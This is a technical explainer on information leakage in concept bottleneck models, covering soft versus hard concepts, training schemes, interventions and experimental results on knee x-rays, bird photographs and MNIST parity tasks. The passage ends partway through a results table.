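# Information leakage in concept bottleneck models, and whether hard bottlenecks give more faithful explanations

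## What a concept bottleneck is and what would make its explanations faithful

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two steps. It first uses an input, such as an image, to predict a set of named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "red wing". It then computes the answer from those predicted concepts, which serve as the explanation. An ordinary neural network goes straight from pixels to a diagnosis or a species name, through layers of numbers that have no agreed meaning. Researchers can search such a network for a concept after training, but the network may never have learned it, and even when they find it, they have no clean way to change it to see how the answer changes.

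Research groups were building face and animal recognisers on human-chosen attributes in 2009, before the approach had its current name, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the approach with a simple method for converting an existing network. The method resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a term to the training loss that trains each unit to predict its concept.

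A persistent concern about these models is leakage, in which the numbers in the concept layer carry information beyond what the concept names describe. If the model's answer comes to depend on that information, the explanation is wrong about what the model used. An obvious remedy is a "hard" bottleneck, which passes each concept on as a plain yes or no. Whether this makes the explanations faithful depends on how "faithful" is defined and on which part of the remedy is responsible for any improvement.

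### The two parts of the model

Take an x-ray of a knee, and suppose the task is to grade how severe the osteoarthritis is. The concept predictor, g, turns the image x into a short list of numbers: one for bone spurs, one for narrowing of the joint space, and so on. The label predictor, f, turns that list into a grade. The whole model is

label = f(g(x)).

The image appears in this formula only inside g, so it can affect the grade only through the concepts. Training the model requires triples (x, c, y), where x is the image, c is the true concept values as noted by a radiologist, and y is the true grade. Once trained, the model needs only the image to predict the grade.

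Most of the model is in g. Koh and colleagues used a large pretrained image network for g. Their f was a small three-layer network for knees and a single linear layer for birds. When f is a linear layer, a user can look up how much weight each concept has for each answer.

The standard datasets come from those two applications. The knee x-rays are from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), and the version Koh and colleagues prepared has 36,369 images of single knees from 4,172 patients. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the scale radiologists usually use for severity, with its two lowest levels merged to leave four. The ten concepts are also clinical grades, for bone spurs, joint-space narrowing and sclerosis (abnormally dense bone) at different places in the joint.

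The bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Their marks were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that were then present in at least ten species. As a result, all training photographs of a species have identical concept values, even those in which the wings are hidden, whereas knees of the same grade can have different values.

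### Soft and hard concepts

A neural network does not produce a yes or a no by itself. For each concept it produces a real number, the logit, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns this into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes about 0.88. A soft concept is one that the model hands to f as such a number. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, describe it as a real-valued quantity that stands for confidence in the concept's presence. Some models pass on logits and others probabilities, but the information is the same, since one can compute either from the other. (On OAI the concepts are grades, and g predicts them by regression. The values that f receives are still real numbers, so they count as soft.)

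A hard concept reaches f as 0 or 1, but the literature uses "hard" for two different procedures. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) applies a threshold to each predicted probability, or picks the most probable option when concepts are mutually exclusive, as wing colours are. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) instead samples many binary concept vectors from the predicted probabilities, runs f on each, and averages the outputs.

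An example with one concept and invented numbers shows the difference between thresholding and averaging. Suppose g gives a bone spur a probability of 0.7, and f puts the chance of severe arthritis at 0.9 with a spur and 0.2 without one. Thresholding gives an answer of 0.9, and averaging gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the probability of the spur falls to 0.6, the thresholded answer stays at 0.9 and the averaged answer drops to 0.62. So under averaging, g's exact probability affects the final answer even though f receives only zeros and ones. That probability can move the answer only along the straight line between 0.2 and 0.9, so f cannot use the difference between 0.63 and 0.64 as a code for other information. But a list of yeses and noes still does not fully determine an averaging model's answer.

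### Three ways of training

Let L_Y be the loss on the label and L_C the loss on the concepts, added up over all of them. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes, in which every sum runs over the training examples:

- Independent training chooses g to minimise Σ L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(c), y).
- Sequential training finds g in the same way, freezes it, and then chooses f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
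- Joint training chooses f and g together to minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)].

The concept weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors in joint training. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

The training schemes differ in what f learns from. In independent training, f learns from true concept values but receives g's predictions at test time. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training f on g's predictions, so if g often misses spurs on one side of the joint, f can learn to compensate. Joint training also uses label errors to update g. A value that describes the bone spur slightly less accurately but predicts the grade much better will then lower the total loss, and the smaller λ is, the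 more the loss falls.

### Intervention

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time and recomputes the answer. For example, a radiologist who notices that a predicted bone spur is an image artefact can set that concept to "absent", and f returns a new grade. With hard concepts or probabilities, the new value is 0 or 1. With logits, certainty would require an infinite value, so Koh and colleagues used the 5th or 95th percentile of the logits seen in training instead.

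In the general case, an intervention replaces the predicted values of the concepts in any chosen set S with their true values and leaves the other predictions and the rest of the model unchanged. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines such an intervention as harmful if it increases the expected loss. This can happen when f has come to rely on other information in a predicted value, because the radiologist deletes that information when she overwrites the value.

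The obvious use of an intervention is to correct a mistaken concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) adds that an expert can supply a concept as a hint before the model has processed the image. It also treats the response to interventions as "an operational test" of whether the model uses its concepts correctly. If a network instead predicts the concepts and the grade in parallel from the same image, changing a concept doesn't affect the grade, so the concepts don't explain the grade even if they are all accurate. In a CBM, changing a concept can change the grade, and a user can check whether it changes as an expert's judgement would.

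If the grade changes when the radiologist changes the model's value for the bone spur, then the grade depends on that value, but it may depend on other things as well. The test also doesn't show what causes the patient's arthritis. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could then make the grade more accurate, even though reducing the actual swelling would not change the arthritis.

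Interventions also assume that the predicted concepts match the true ones. Koh and colleagues proposed estimating this from concept accuracy on held-out data. For yes-or-no concepts, accuracy is a coarse measure, because predictions of 0.9 and 0.7 both count as correct when a spur is present. We need a measure of information to study what else the difference between those predictions might convey.

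### Mutual information and leakage

The mutual information I(A;B) is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, in bits. It equals H(A), the uncertainty about A, minus H(A|B), the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known.

Suppose half the knees in a collection have severe arthritis and half have mild. The uncertainty about a knee's grade is then 1 bit. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the severe knees and 20 per cent of the mild ones have a bone spur. Learning whether a knee has a spur reduces the uncertainty about its grade to −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. The mutual information between spur and grade is the difference, about 0.28 bits.

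Now add a concept predictor with these outputs for "bone spur":

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Spur present | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Spur absent | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, all of these predictions are correct. But each number occurs in only one of the four cells, so it identifies the grade as well as the spur. The soft concept contains 1 bit of information about the grade, while the true concept contains 0.28. The extra 0.72 bits are leakage, which is information in the predicted concepts that the true concept values do not contain and that the label predictor can use. Ragkousis and Parbhoo write the same quantity as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the soft concepts ĉ give about the label y when the hard concepts c are known. The extra information can also be about a different concept, as when the number for bone spurs indicates the joint space.

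Definitions of leakage differ. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. Under this definition, surplus information that f ignores is not leakage.

The ordinary concept loss does not rule out a table like the one above. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training pushes each component of the concept layer to encode all of its concept, but does not require it to encode only that concept. In the worst case, a single component could encode the entire image and still satisfy the training objective. They propose a stricter requirement that the component provide no further information about the image once the true value of its concept is known.

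### Two factors that usually change together

Rounding the outputs in the table to 1 and 0 would remove the leak. Training f on true concepts would also stop f from exploiting it, because f would never learn that 0.9 means "severe". These two choices can be made separately, which gives four cases.

| | f learns from true concepts | f learns from predicted concepts |
|---|---|---|
| f receives soft values at test time | Soft independent model. The decimals may carry extra information, but f has had no training in using it. | Soft sequential and soft joint models. f can learn to use the decimals, and in joint training g adapts them to the label. |
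| f receives hard values at test time | The usual "hard CBM". f receives no decimals and has learned only from true values. | f receives no decimals, but it can learn from systematic errors in the zeros and ones. |

As an example of the lower right cell, suppose g often outputs a 1 for "bone spur" in severe knees that have no spur. An f that learns from these outputs will treat "bone spur" as stronger evidence of severity than a real bone spur is. Although the values are binary, they still carry information beyond whether a spur is present. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the concepts take.

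Havasi and colleagues, like Ragkousis and Parbhoo, define hard CBMs as independently trained. Comparing such a model with a soft joint one therefore changes both the training method and the type of concept value. Explanations in the literature can also combine these two factors. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that hard CBMs cannot leak by definition, because they learn concepts independently of the task and convert them to binary values. Preventing leakage may require both properties, or one may be nearly sufficient. Separating their effects requires holding one factor fixed, for instance by comparing a hard model with a soft independent one.

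### Missing concepts and side channels

Suppose that in the invented collection of knees, the image determines the grade. The concept "bone spur" supplies 0.28 of the 1 bit, and the other 0.72 bits are in the image but not in the concept. A concept set is complete when it contains all the information the input has about the label, which Havasi and colleagues write as I(y; x | c) = 0. Verghese and colleagues call a set incomplete whenever the concepts leave any uncertainty about the label, H(Y|C) > 0. The two definitions agree if the image determines the label. If it does not, say because radiologists disagree about borderline knees, a set can contain all the x-ray's information about the grade and still be incomplete under Verghese and colleagues' stricter definition.

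Leakage improves accuracy when the concept set is incomplete, because without it the model lacks information it needs to predict the label. In the example, the leak supplied exactly the 0.72 bits that were missing.

Designers can also open a route for that information on purpose. A side channel, also called a residual, bypass or sidepath, is any path from the input to the label that does not pass through the named concepts. The label predictor then has the form f(g(x), z), where z is a set of additional, unlabelled numbers that the model computes from the image. Koh and colleagues noted in 2020 that a user can then no longer cleanly intervene on one concept, because the side channel may be conveying the same concept unseen. Espinosa Zarlenga treats side channels as a form of leakage, but keeping the two apart is more useful here because only side channels are visible in the model's design.

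### What a faithful explanation requires

An explanation is faithful if it states what determined the answer. For a CBM, this means that the answer depends only on the stated concepts (the dependence condition) and that each concept value represents the concept it is labeled with (the meaning condition).

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe a model that fails on dependence. Its linear label predictor f receives the concepts and one additional unit from a side channel. If that unit encodes the label, f can give it all the weight. We can then inspect f completely, and every concept may be correct, but the prediction doesn't depend on the concepts. Debot and Marra call a prediction "representation interpretable" only if it comes exclusively from interpretable units. This is close to the dependence condition,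 though they add that one must exclude leakage separately.

A concept value can be correct without reflecting what its name describes. In CUB, all birds of a species share their concept values, so a concept predictor can get "black legs" right by recognising the species from its plumage, even when a branch hides the legs. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, hold that a concept should depend on the relevant part of the input, and this one would not. Even if the value were binary, correct and part of the only route to the answer, the explanation "this species, because of the black legs" would be backwards, because the model would have inferred the legs from the species.

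Leakage can violate either condition, depending on how the model displays its concepts. Havasi and colleagues imagine an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs both have. The concept predictor makes "fur" slightly more probable than "tail" for cats and slightly less probable for dogs, and the label predictor learns to compare the two. If the user sees only "fur: yes, tail: yes", the label depends on exact probabilities that the explanation leaves out, so the dependence condition fails. If the user sees 0.95 and 0.90, the explanation leaves out nothing, but the label predictor uses the difference between the numbers to identify a cat, so the meaning condition fails. Thresholding both values to 1 removes the difference in either case, but it doesn't solve the problem of the legs behind the branch.

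## 2020 to early 2021: the first models and the first signs of leakage

Early attribute-based recognisers were less accurate than end-to-end networks, so Koh and colleagues first measured how much accuracy a model loses when it has a bottleneck. They trained independent, sequential and joint CBMs on the knee x-rays (OAI) and the bird photographs (CUB). For comparison, they trained a standard model with the same layers but no concept loss, so the units in its bottleneck layer do not correspond to particular concepts.

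### Accuracy with a bottleneck

In the table, the error for knee grades is the root mean square error (RMSE) on a scale from 0 to 3. The error for bird species is the fraction of test photographs the model misclassifies.

| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error rate) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
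| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 | 0.093 |

The standard model does not output concepts, so Koh and colleagues filled in its last two columns by training linear probes, simple models that predict each concept from the network's internal activations. The probes made clearly larger errors than the CBMs, which supports training on the concepts from the start if one knows which ones matter.

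The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. The sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate than the standard model, and the independent model's small advantage was within the variation between training runs. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did roughly as well as the standard model trained on all of it.

The independent and sequential models misidentified about 24 per cent of the bird photographs, against 17.5 per cent for the standard model. Joint training closed most of this gap, which Koh and colleagues attribute to the joint model being "allowed to modify the concepts to improve task performance". Leakage arises in much the same way, but the concept errors gave no reason to suspect it, because the joint model had the lowest average concept error of the three bottleneck models on birds.

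The way they chose the concept weight λ may also have favoured leakage. They took the value that gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high on validation data, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. A bird model whose exact concept values carry extra information about the species can still pass a concept accuracy check, and that information will improve its label accuracy.

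The bottleneck did make models less reliant on one shortcut, the background of the photograph. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that in training each species always appeared in one type of place. At test time they changed which backgrounds went with which species. The standard model then misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the CBMs between 48 and 50 per cent. Several species share each concept, so in training each concept appeared against several types of background and was less closely tied to any one of them. Koh and colleagues warn that another set of concepts, or another kind of shift, might not give the same benefit.

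### Interventions that helped and interventions that did not

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's interventions by replacing predicted concepts with their true values from the dataset. For knees, they ranked the ten concepts by how much correcting each one alone improved the predicted grades on validation data, and corrected them in that order. Two corrections reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Because most of the true values came from a single radiologist, Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but add that only a study with human users could establish this.

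For birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, because a person looking at a wing would name its colour rather than answer a separate question about each possible colour. They picked the groups at random and needed several corrections to produce a large gain.

In the same experiments, the independent model had a slightly higher error than the sequential and joint models before any correction, but a lower error once all ten knee concepts were set to their true values. Koh and colleagues attributed this to training, since only the independent model's f had been trained on true concepts, the same kind of input it received after a full correction.

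They also trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, which puts far more weight on the grade than on the concepts. Giving this model the true concepts slightly *increased* its error. If its concept values had encoded only the named concepts, correcting them should have reduced the error. Verghese and colleagues later formalised this kind of harm and found more of it when the concept set is incomplete.

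On birds, the joint model was the most accurate CBM before intervention and the only one that interventions did not improve. Koh and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was their use of percentiles to intervene on logits. So they trained another joint model whose f received probabilities, which can be set directly to 0 or 1. Interventions worked better on this model, but its error before intervention was 0.224, compared with 0.199 for the first joint model. They guessed that the sigmoid function makes training harder.

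Leakage would explain all three results, but it is not the only possible explanation. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer f in their knee models with a linear one, interventions became less effective even in the independent model, whose f had not been trained on predicted concepts. They could not explain why. They concluded that label accuracy and concept accuracy together do not determine how well interventions will work. To show that a model leaks, researchers needed a test that did not depend on interventions.

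### The one-concept test

Margeloiu and colleagues devised such a test in 2021. They trained knee models with only one concept in the bottleneck, for each of the ten concepts and each training scheme, keeping λ at 1 as in the original experiments. They compared each model with what they call a concept oracle, a label predictor trained and tested on the true value of the concept. A predicted bone spur should not be more informative about the grade than the actual bone spur, so a model with a working bottleneck should not beat the oracle by much.

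| Model | RMSE with one concept (range over the ten) | RMSE with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The worst joint model had an error of 0.50, lower than the best oracle's 0.59. The joint model's error also had little to do with how informative the concept was. The tenth concept was among the least useful to the oracle, which had an error of 0.80 with it, yet the joint model did best with this concept, with an error of 0.44. The standard model, which had no concept training, had about the same error. A single number meant to grade one feature of the knee therefore carried roughly as much information about overall severity as an end-to-end network could extract from the x-ray.

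Adding the other nine concepts reduced the joint model's error only slightly, to 0.42. The oracle's error fell to 0.16, because the ten true concepts together nearly determine the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that joint training leaves no real concept bottleneck. They point out that the model represents each concept with a real number, even though the concept often has only a few possible values, which leaves room for extra information about the label.

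They regard the independent and sequential models as similar to the oracle, because neither model trains g to predict the grade. This is roughly right, but the sequential model had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, an early hint that leakage can occur without joint training. Even the independent model had a lower error for six of them, by up to 0.05. A well-fitted oracle should predict about as well as is possible from the true concept alone, so the soft predictions probably contained a little more information than the concept did. For example, g might give a slightly raised value for bone spurs to a knee that has none but shows other signs of disease. If f has learned that spurs indicate severe arthritis, it would then raise the predicted grade a little, which would often make the prediction more accurate.

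The one-concept test is strong evidence that joint training can produce a large leak, but it doesn't show how much the original ten-concept model leaked. A single concept leaves most of the grade unexplained, so leakage can improve the model's predictions by an unusually large amount. With all ten concepts, the joint model was no more accurate than the sequential one. The result also depends on λ, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge.

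### What the concepts respond to

The same paper used Integrated Gradients to examine how f uses the concepts on the bird data. This method moves the inputs gradually from a neutral baseline to their actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each one, which gives a map of how important each concept was to the answer. The paper argued that if a CBM uses its concepts as intended, its map should resemble the oracle's.

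Margeloiu and colleagues measured the resemblance with R², the share of the variation in one map that the other accounts for. R² was 0.47 between the oracle and the sequential model, and 0.24 between the oracle and the joint model. They took these low values as a sign that the predicted concepts were serving as proxies for information about the species. This is weaker evidence than the one-concept test, because many of CUB's 112 attributes overlap, so two label predictors could identify the same species from different attributes without any leakage. The sequential and joint models differed even more from each other than from the oracle, with an R² of only 0.07.

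They then applied similar methods to the concept predictor g, to find which pixels it used for each concept. The saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three saliency methods they tried highlighted the leg. The models had predicted the concept correctly on these photographs, and the independent model did no better than the joint one.

The independent model's g learns only from concept labels, so pressure to predict the species can't be why its maps miss the leg. More likely, CUB's species-level labels let g predict the leg colour from the rest of the bird. Neither training f on true concepts nor rounding the predictions would prevent this.

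Margeloiu and colleagues cautioned that existing saliency methods may be ill-equipped for concept bottlenecks, but later work supports their finding, some of it without saliency maps. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) again found that saliency maps for bird images did not match the named parts, and that models could predict an attribute such as bill length without seeing the relevant part. In one test in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept the image region that determines a concept fixed and measured how far they could move the prediction by altering everything else. They found that many concept predictors depend on irrelevant regions, even when the training data offer no shortcut. They treat this as a separate problem from leakage because it concerns where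 in the image a concept value comes from, not whether the value contains information about the label.

Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that achieves the goals of CBMs, which are to show how important each concept is, predict labels from the concepts alone, and allow effective interventions. Interventions worked best on the independent model according to both their main text and the original experiments, although one of their figure captions states that they worked better on the joint and sequential models. Their saliency maps suggest that the meaning of the concepts is uncertain even with independent training.

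### Why joint training rewards leakage

As Havasi and colleagues point out, slightly distorting the concept values raises the concept loss only a little but can greatly reduce the label loss. Invented numbers for their cat-and-dog classifier, in which both animals have fur and a tail, illustrate how large the incentive to distort them is.

Suppose that half the animals are cats and half are dogs, and that a concept predictor with nothing to hide would output 0.95 for both concepts on every image. Now let it output (0.95, 0.90) for cats and (0.90, 0.95) for dogs. The usual loss for a concept that is present and has predicted probability p is −ln p, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Lowering one of the two values from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the concept loss by

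ln(0.95/0.90) ≈ 0.054 nats.

The label loss changes much more. Without the code, the best f can do is give each animal a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. With the code, f can predict the animal from which concept has the higher value, and its loss can fall almost to zero. Joint training multiplies the concept loss by λ, so the code lowers the total loss whenever 0.054λ is less than 0.693, which means any λ below about 12.8. The bird models in the original experiments used the same kind of concept loss with λ = 0.01, at which the code would add about 0.0005 nats to the weighted concept loss.

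If a designer raised λ to 20, a gap of 0.05 would no longer reduce the total loss, but a gap of 0.01 would. Using outputs of 0.95 and 0.94 adds only ln(0.95/0.94) ≈ 0.0106 nats to the concept loss before weighting, so this gap reduces the total loss for λ up to about 65. In general, a small gap of size δ reduces the total loss as long as λ is below roughly 0.66/δ. A larger λ therefore shrinks the gap the model can use as a code, but using a small enough one still lowers the loss.

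In practice a very small code is harder to use, because f has to amplify it. Suppose f computes the probability of "cat" by multiplying the difference between the two values by a weight and applying the sigmoid. To output a probability of 99 per cent, f needs a weight of about 92 for a gap of 0.05 and about 460 for a gap of 0.01. Penalties on large weights make this difficult, and random variation in g's outputs can obscure a small gap. The code is much easier to use if f receives logits. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 correspond to logits of about 2.94 and 2.20, so a weight of about 6 is enough. This may partly explain why the joint bird model became less accurate when its f received probabilities, though Koh and colleagues did not test this.

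The knee models use squared error, so these thresholds don't apply to them, but the one-concept test gives a rough idea of the incentive. With the tenth concept, the squared label error was 0.79² ≈ 0.62 for the independent model and 0.44² ≈ 0.19 for the joint model. At λ = 1, the joint model's squared concept error could therefore grow by up to 0.43 and its total loss would still be lower than the independent model's. Koh and colleagues had rescaled the concepts to a standard deviation of 1, so this is a large increase, over two-fifths of the error from always predicting the concept's average.

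The incentive disappears only if label errors don't influence g, as in independent and sequential training. A sequentially trained f can still learn to use any extra information that g's outputs happen to contain.

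## Mid-2021: leakage without joint training

Concept bottleneck models can leak information even when training does not reward leakage. In May 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues judged sequential models to be close to their concept oracle. A month later, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a sequential model can predict the label far better than the true concepts allow.

### The parity experiment

The main test used MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images. The label was whether the digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The true value of both concepts was then "no" for every image, so the true concepts had no mutual information with the label and could not be used to predict it with better than 50 per cent accuracy.

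Mahinpei and colleagues trained the model sequentially, using networks with two hidden layers of 128 units for both g and f. The model classified 69 per cent of the test images correctly.

Because g was trained without any 4s, a raised probability for "is a 4" can't be defended here on the grounds that the digit, such as a careless 9, looks a bit like a 4. g had learned only to give low probabilities, and the information about parity was in how low they were.

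The experiment had no hard version for comparison. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) added one, with 3 and 4 as the missing digits. Their f was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the three training images with the most similar concept values and takes the majority label. Its accuracy was 67.3 per cent with soft values and 50.5 per cent with thresholded ones. Because f learned from predicted concepts in both cases, only the type of value differed, and thresholding was enough to remove the leak here.

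Independent training would very probably have removed the leakage too, because f's only training input would have been "no, no", paired equally often with odd and even. Neither paper tried this.

The parity experiment is an extreme case because its data contain no examples of either concept. When Lockhart and colleagues left the 3s and 4s in, the true concepts determined the parity of those two digits but gave no information about the parity of the other eight, so a model using only the true concepts could reach an accuracy of about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent. The hard model got 59.6 per cent and the soft one 64.2. The gap was under 5 percentage points, down from about 17 without the 3s and 4s. Perhaps training on real 3s and 4s makes g arrange the images more by the features that mark those digits and less by other features.

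### Distance from the boundary

Mahinpei and colleagues explain the leak geometrically. The simplest concept predictor computes its logit as w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The decision boundary is the set of inputs with a logit of 0, and the distance from an input x to it is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. The logit is therefore the signed distance from the boundary multiplied by the fixed number ‖w‖, where the sign shows which side the input is on. A probability preserves both the side and the distance, but thresholding keeps only the side. If the label varies with distance from the boundary, the probability contains information about the label, whatever the concept is. The same holds for the last hidden layer of a deep network, where the inputs to this calculation are learned features.

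Lockhart and colleagues built a two-dimensional dataset that illustrates this. It has four clusters of points, and the concept is unrelated to the label. A horizontal line at height zero separates the points with the concept from those without it. The last column shows the probabilities that g would assign to the cluster centres if its logit were equal to the height.

| Centre of cluster | Concept | Label | Probability of concept |
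|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | no | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | no | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | yes | 1 | 0.88 |

From a "yes" or "no" alone, f can predict the label no better than chance, but from the probability it can learn that values near 0.27 and 0.88 go with label 1. In the experiment, where the clusters have some spread, accuracy was 85.6 per cent with soft values and 49.5 per cent with hard ones. Lockhart and colleagues also made a version in which no point has the concept, like the digits with no 4s or 5s. There g learns a boundary beyond all the data, and distance from it still orders the points. Accuracy was 98.1 per cent with soft values and 47.4 per cent with hard ones.

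For the digits, Mahinpei and colleagues checked the explanation with principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction along which a set of images varies most. An image's position along this direction predicted parity with 86 per cent accuracy. The outputs for "is a 4" and "is a 5" had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with this position, so each roughly tracked a quantity that predicted parity.

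How much information leaks depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In another synthetic dataset from Mahinpei and colleagues, each point has two input features and belongs to exactly one of three concepts, and the label boundary cuts across the concepts. A model given the true concepts predicted the label correctly 74.5 per cent of the time. A sequential model reached 95.9 per cent, even though its concept predictions were only 87.0 per cent accurate. A network that worked directly from the two features reached 99.3 per cent. When Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the sequential model's concept values, they found the original data only mildly distorted. Putting a sigmoid on g's outputs distorted the layout more, and label accuracy fell to 89.5 per cent. A designer who saw only the 95.9 per cent figure might well conclude that the three concepts were nearly sufficient for the task,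 although a model given the true concepts gets about a quarter of the labels wrong.

### Random concepts

If the geometric explanation is right, soft concept values can be useful even when the concepts mean nothing. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, again with parity as the label. To make each concept, they drew a random weight for each of the 784 pixels, summed each image's weighted pixel values, and called the concept true if the sum fell below a random cut-off. Each concept is therefore one side of a random hyperplane, or flat boundary, in the space of images. They trained one set of models on the soft predictions of these concepts and another on their binary values, and averaged the accuracy over ten runs.

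| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft values were better in every row, and their advantage grew from 3.4 to 14.1 percentage points. With 100 concepts, the soft model's accuracy approached the 99 per cent that a similar network achieved from the pixels, so most of the images' information about parity had passed through a layer of meaningless concepts.

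In the hard column, a hundred meaningless binary concepts predicted parity with 78.3 per cent accuracy, which suggests that binary values don't solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues base their warning about hard concepts on this result.

The questions were probably not quite meaningless, though. All the random weights lay between 0 and 1, so a weighted sum of the 784 pixel values mostly reflects how much ink the digit contains. Each concept would then be close to "this digit has less than a certain amount of ink". A 0 usually takes more ink than a 1, so in this set of four digits the amount of ink is a reasonable clue to parity. Together, many such concepts measure the ink more finely, like the marks on a ruler. This would also explain why the hard accuracy barely moved between 50 and 100 concepts, since a finer measurement can't add information about parity that the amount of ink doesn't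 carry. Including negative weights would have made the test cleaner.

Even so, the hard result is not leakage in the sense used here, because the information is in the true values of the concepts. It undermines the common inference that if a model predicts well using a set of concepts, those concepts are a sensible account of the label. Later work found the same with random words in place of concepts, and also found that leakage in the strict sense can survive rounding.

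### A missing concept

Designers rarely have a complete concept set, so Mahinpei and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew exactly which concept was missing. They drew three independent random numbers x, y and z, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and gave the model seven non-linear functions of them as input. The three concepts were whether x, y and z are positive, and the label was whether at least two of them are. They then trained a CBM with concepts for x and y only. They trained this model jointly, so the one-concept test gave reason to expect a leak. With this dataset, one can calculate how accurately the model could have predicted the label from the true x and y concepts alone.

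Half the time x and y have the same sign, and the label is settled. In the other half the signs differ and the label depends entirely on z, so any guess is right half the time. The highest possible accuracy from the two true concepts is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75 per cent.

A network that Mahinpei and colleagues trained on the true values got exactly that. They put the maximum at about 83 per cent, reasoning that two concepts supply two-thirds of the information and a guess supplies half of the remaining third. That would be correct if each concept settled a third of the cases, but under a majority vote the third concept decides the outcome in half of them.

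They also report AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. When the label is predicted from the two true concepts, half the positive examples have x and y both positive and outrank every negative. The other half have mixed signs, so they outrank the half of the negatives in which both are negative and tie with the rest. This gives 1/2 + 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/4) = 0.875, which again matches the trained network. The joint CBM had an AUC of 0.999. The true concepts leave an average of half a bit of uncertainty about the label, and the joint CBM recovered nearly all of this missing information through two units that were supposed to represent only those concepts.

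Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent when the concept weight λ was 0.1 or less. At high values of λ, it dropped well below an ordinary network's, as expected if the concept loss left little capacity to encode z.

### An extra unit

Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding a third unit with no assigned concept, hoping it would encode z so that the labelled units would not. This requires joint training, since there are no labels for the missing concept. To locate the information, they measured how well each unit alone predicts each concept. Because the three concepts are independent, a unit without leakage should have an AUC near 1 for its own concept and near 0.5 for the others.

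| Model | AUC of the x and y units for their own concepts | AUC of the x and y units for z |
|---|---|---|
| All three concepts labelled | above 0.999 | 0.64 and 0.66 |
| z missing, no extra unit | 0.97 and 0.98 | 0.75 and 0.74 |
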